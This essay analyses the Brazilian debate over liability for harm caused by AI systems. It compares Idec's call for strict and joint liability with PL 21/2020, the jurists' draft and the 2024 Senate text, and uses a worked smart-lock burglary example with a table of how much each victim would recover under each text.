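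## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Idec wanted the companies behind an AI system to compensate victims without proof of fault, with each company liable for the whole loss. A human reviewer can correct a credit score but cannot undo a burglary or a car accident, so victims of such harms need compensation.

### Fault, risk and proof

Under fault-based liability, the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless or caused the harm on purpose. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, but the victim still has to show a loss and connect it to the company's product or activity.

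Joint liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. The company that pays can then try to recover the other companies' shares from them. Without joint liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim bears part of the loss if one of them is bankrupt.

Reversing the burden of proof helps the victim less than strict liability does. If the law presumes fault, the company has to prove that it was careful, and it loses if the evidence is unclear. But if it succeeds, it owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay.

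Brazilian law already combined fault-based, strict and joint liability. Article 927 of the Civil Code bases liability on unlawful acts, which usually requires fault, but imposes strict liability where a law requires it or where an activity by its nature creates risks for others. Articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Code impose strict liability for defective products and services, and the Code makes suppliers who share responsibility jointly liable. Article 37 § 6 of the Constitution makes public bodies and private providers of public services strictly liable for harm their agents cause.

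### A default for future rules

Article 6 (VI) of PL 21/2020 required public authorities, when making rules on the liability of AI developers and operators, to base that liability on fault unless a law provided otherwise. It did not itself settle any claim for compensation. The rules also had to consider each company's actual participation and how it could show compliance through reasonable efforts, in line with international standards and best market practice. Under the text that the Câmara dos Deputados approved, a company that followed usual industry practice could therefore have had a good defence, even if that practice protected people poorly.

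Idec proposed a replacement that kept most of the clause's opening words but made strict and joint liability the default, in accordance with the Consumer Code and the Civil Code. By keeping those words, it also kept a weakness that Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, had pointed out at the commission's liability panel on 13 May 2022. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he saw little sense in a law that merely states a preference for one type of liability, because a later law would have to set the actual rule. Idec's clause would have steered future rules toward strict and joint liability, but a victim might not have been able to rely on it alone.

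### Why Idec wanted strict and joint liability

Idec began with article 927, arguing that AI is a risky activity because it involves a complex chain of companies, machine learning produces unpredictable results, and the effects can be unknown or discriminatory. This is convincing for a self-driving car but less so for a film recommendation app, which Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer at BMA Advogados, mentioned on the panel as a system with very little potential for harm. Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Studies in Civil Liability, argued that an activity need not be dangerous to fall under article 927, so a system that discriminates would also count.

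Idec cited articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Code and considered the whole supply chain, including software developers, jointly liable to consumers for products that lack the safety people expect or come with inadequate information about risks. It warned that fault-based liability would cause unprecedented harm to consumers by preventing effective compensation. It called fault-based liability for public bodies "flagrantly unconstitutional" because of article 37 § 6 of the Constitution.

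Idec's most practical argument was that victims would have to understand exactly what went wrong before they could accuse anyone of carelessness. An AI system may fail because of poor data, weak security or something it learned in use, and its developers hold most of the information needed to identify the cause. Idec gave the examples of a self-driving car that fails to recognise an object and runs someone over, a break-in after a smart lock fails, and hacked toys that put children in danger.

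Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, told the commission that victims would struggle most to prove that the AI system caused the harm, and strict liability still requires that proof. Rosenvald added that a supplier could deny any defect by arguing that the machine had worked perfectly and caused the harm through its own autonomy. He wanted courts to treat the lack of an emergency shutdown as a defect in itself.

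Finally, Idec argued that fault-based liability would make AI products less safe, since companies would have less reason to monitor quality along the supply chain. It offered no data for this. In a joint paper summarised in the Senado Federal final report, the AI ethics society AIRES and a university in Rio Grande do Sul argued instead that fault-based liability encourages good governance. It does give companies a reason to be careful, since they can avoid liability that way. But the two organisations favoured this rule only where neither opaque algorithms nor trade secrets hid the evidence, so they accepted much of Idec's argument about proof.

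### Two paragraphs missing from Idec's letter

PL 21/2020 had already addressed some of these objections. Under article 6 § 3, companies whose AI systems harmed consumers would be liable regardless of fault. Article 6 § 4 repeated the Constitution's rule on public bodies almost word for word, so Idec's constitutional objection does not apply to the text as passed.

Idec discussed neither paragraph. It may have been working from an earlier version of the bill, possibly one without them, since its quotation of article 6 (VI) differs slightly from the final text and it relied on a note that the data protection commission of the Rio de Janeiro bar association (OAB-RJ) wrote about the substitute bill. But Idec wrote its letter nine months after the vote, and speakers on the May panel had already referred to the bill's special rules for consumers and for the state.

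Idec's objection that the bill made fault the default basis for liability still holds outside consumer relations. Article 17 of the Consumer Code narrowed this gap by treating everyone harmed by a defective product or service as a consumer. The pedestrian in Idec's example could probably have relied on it, but a company that bought AI for its own business often could not.

Idec's other surviving objection concerns joint liability. Under § 3, each company was liable only to the extent that it actually participated in the harmful event. The paragraph also required compliance with the Consumer Code, so a court might have preserved joint liability, but a company could have argued that the newer law set a special limit for AI.

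Idec quoted the OAB-RJ commission's argument that it made no sense to protect people less against harm from AI than against harm from other human activities. The limit in § 3 could have reduced protection in this way, even for consumers.

### A smart lock that opens for a burglar

Suppose a company sells and remotely operates a smart lock, using another firm's software. The lock opens for a burglar, who steals goods worth R$10,000. A court finds the seller 70% responsible for how it configured the lock and the developer 30% responsible for a flaw in the software. The developer is insolvent and cannot pay anything.

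If the victim is a householder, she is a consumer. Under § 3 of the bill, she would not have to prove fault, but the seller would owe her only R$7,000. Under rules based on Idec's clause, the seller would owe her R$10,000 and could try to recover R$3,000 from the developer, but would be unlikely to succeed. The Consumer Code would also give her R$10,000 if an ordinary lock failed in the same way, so under the bill she could receive R$3,000 less because her lock used AI.

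Suppose the victim is a storage company that fits the lock to units it rents out, and the court does not regard it as a consumer. Under rules that followed the bill's default and divided the loss by participation, the company would recover R$7,000 if it proved the seller had been careless, and nothing otherwise. Idec's default would again give it R$10,000.

Dividing the loss also brings back the problem of evidence. Someone has to work out the 70% and the 30%, which is difficult if the software is opaque. The bill had no rule on who had to prove the shares. Rosenvald told the commission that strict liability makes joint liability possible, because the companies can argue about fault among themselves after the victim has been paid.

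But joint liability can be harsh on a small company. If the seller were insolvent instead, the developer would owe the full R$10,000 even though it had contributed 30% of the harm. Gustavo Camargo, another speaker at the hearings, warned that rules that ignored these differences could hurt the weakest suppliers.

Idec proposed neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund, either of which could protect both victims and small suppliers. All four members of the liability panel spoke in favour of such solutions, although Schreiber asked who would pay into a fund and who would manage it.

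### The case for fault or graded rules

Business groups disagreed more about liability than about the rest of the bill. The confederations of industry and insurers wanted fault-based liability. The industry confederation cited the number of companies involved in an AI system and argued that the LGPD had taken the same approach. São Paulo's trade and industry federations expected fault-based liability, combined with supervised self-regulation, to protect users and give companies legal certainty. The telephone company TIM asked the commission to delete § 3 because it made companies strictly liable to consumers.

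The online advertising association IAB Brasil accepted strict liability in consumer relations and wanted fault-based liability elsewhere, much as PL 21/2020 did. The banking federation Febraban preferred to leave liability to existing law. This would have preserved joint liability under the Consumer Code, so on that point Febraban was closer to Idec than to the bill. Publishing, music and film associations opposed making fault-based liability the default because they thought it would harm copyright owners.

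The legal scholar Ivar Hartmann argued that strict liability alone was the worst option, because AI is inherently unpredictable. He wanted the law to require specific good practices instead of guaranteed results, and to exempt companies that followed them from strict liability. This would reward precautions, but if a company followed the practices and its smart lock still failed, the householder would bear the loss even though she had no control over the software.

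Filipe Medon, a member of the commission, asked the panel whether strict liability discourages innovation. Mulholland replied that people had feared this when the Consumer Code introduced strict liability for suppliers in 1990, yet technology had continued to develop. Her comparison is reassuring, but it does not show how many products companies would have launched without the Code.

All four panellists rejected fault-based liability as the default, but none asked the commission to make strict liability the default instead. Schreiber compared a single rule for AI to a single rule for every medical technique. Sampaio gave the example of a doctor who uses an app to help choose a treatment. The Consumer Code makes independent professionals liable only for fault, so the doctor and the app's developer could face different rules over the same mistake. Idec's clause allowed for exceptions in other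 laws, so the doctor would probably still have been liable only for fault. Idec's demand for strict liability in "every use of AI" was harder to reconcile with that exception.

Rules graded by risk could distinguish between such cases. P&D Brasil, an association of technology companies, proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and fault-based liability for the rest. A research centre at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas also wanted the type of liability to depend on risk. In a law article on AI liability in Brazil, Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto criticise the country's approach and favour rules based on the type of AI. Mulholland and Sampaio found grading by risk interesting but premature, because Brazil had debated the subject much less than Europe.

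### The jurists' compromise

The commission still graded liability by risk. Article 27 of the jurists' draft required suppliers and operators to repair harm in full, however autonomous the system was. They were strictly liable if the system posed a high or excessive risk, each to the extent of its participation in the harm. For all other systems, the draft presumed they were at fault and shifted the burden of proof to them.

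Under article 28, a company could avoid liability by proving that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It could also do so by proving that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was solely to blame. The seller of the smart lock could not avoid liability by blaming the burglar if the faulty lock had helped the burglar get in.

Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Consumer Code. Since the Code makes suppliers jointly liable, the householder should recover the full R$10,000. The article also applied the new law's other rules, so a company might have tried to argue that its liability was limited to its participation. But that limit would be hard to reconcile with the statement that consumer cases "remain subject" to the Code.

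Outside consumer relations, the seller's liability would depend on whether the lock used biometric identification, which the draft treated as high-risk. If the lock recognised faces, the seller would be strictly liable, but only for R$7,000. If it opened with a code and only learned its users' routines, it would probably not be high-risk, and the seller could avoid paying by proving that it had been careful.

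A seller that failed to prove this might owe the whole R$10,000. Only the rule on riskier systems limited liability to a party's participation in the harm, and article 942 of the Civil Code makes people who cause harm together jointly liable. The storage company could therefore recover more when a less risky lock failed than when a riskier one did, which the commission probably did not intend.

| | Householder (consumer) | Storage company (not a consumer) |
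|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | R$7,000 | R$7,000 if it proves fault, otherwise nothing |
| Idec's clause | R$10,000 | R$10,000 |
| Jurists' draft, high-risk lock | R$10,000 | R$7,000 |
| Jurists' draft, other lock | R$10,000 | Probably R$10,000, or nothing if the seller proves it was careful |

The amounts for PL 21/2020 and Idec's clause assume that later rules would have followed the defaults in those two texts and that courts would have applied the limit in § 3 literally.

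### Idec's objection in 2024

In April 2024, the Senate committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a preliminary text that still had strict liability for riskier systems and presumed fault for others. In its comments of 8 May, Idec objected that reversing the burden of proof was not enough. It repeated its earlier arguments about opacity and complex supply chains, and added that even the courts were unfamiliar with AI. It also considered presumed fault unconstitutional for public bodies. This objection was stronger than in 2022 because the liability article in the 2024 text made no exception for them.

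Idec asked the senators to make every supplier and operator strictly and jointly liable. The new wording would have applied directly to victims' claims, while Idec's 2022 clause would have guided later rules.

Idec overstated the problem that unexplained failures pose under presumed fault. If nobody can tell why the lock opened, the seller still has to prove that it was careful. Idec's objection is stronger when the seller has good records. The seller could show that it had tested the lock, installed every update and followed industry standards, and the storage company might have no evidence to contradict it. Even if the records were accurate, the storage company would still have lost its goods.

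The text the Senate approved in December 2024 dropped both the strict rule and the general presumption of fault. It left consumer claims to the Consumer Code and other claims to the Civil Code and special laws. Courts would consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when deciding which type of liability applies. Judges would have to reverse the burden of proof if the victim was at a disadvantage or if the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult.

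This is close to what Febraban and most of the liability panel had recommended in 2022. The householder would keep her claim to the full R$10,000. To claim without proving fault, the storage company would probably have to persuade a court that operating a smart lock is a risky activity under article 927. Idec had wanted the law to treat all AI as a risky activity.
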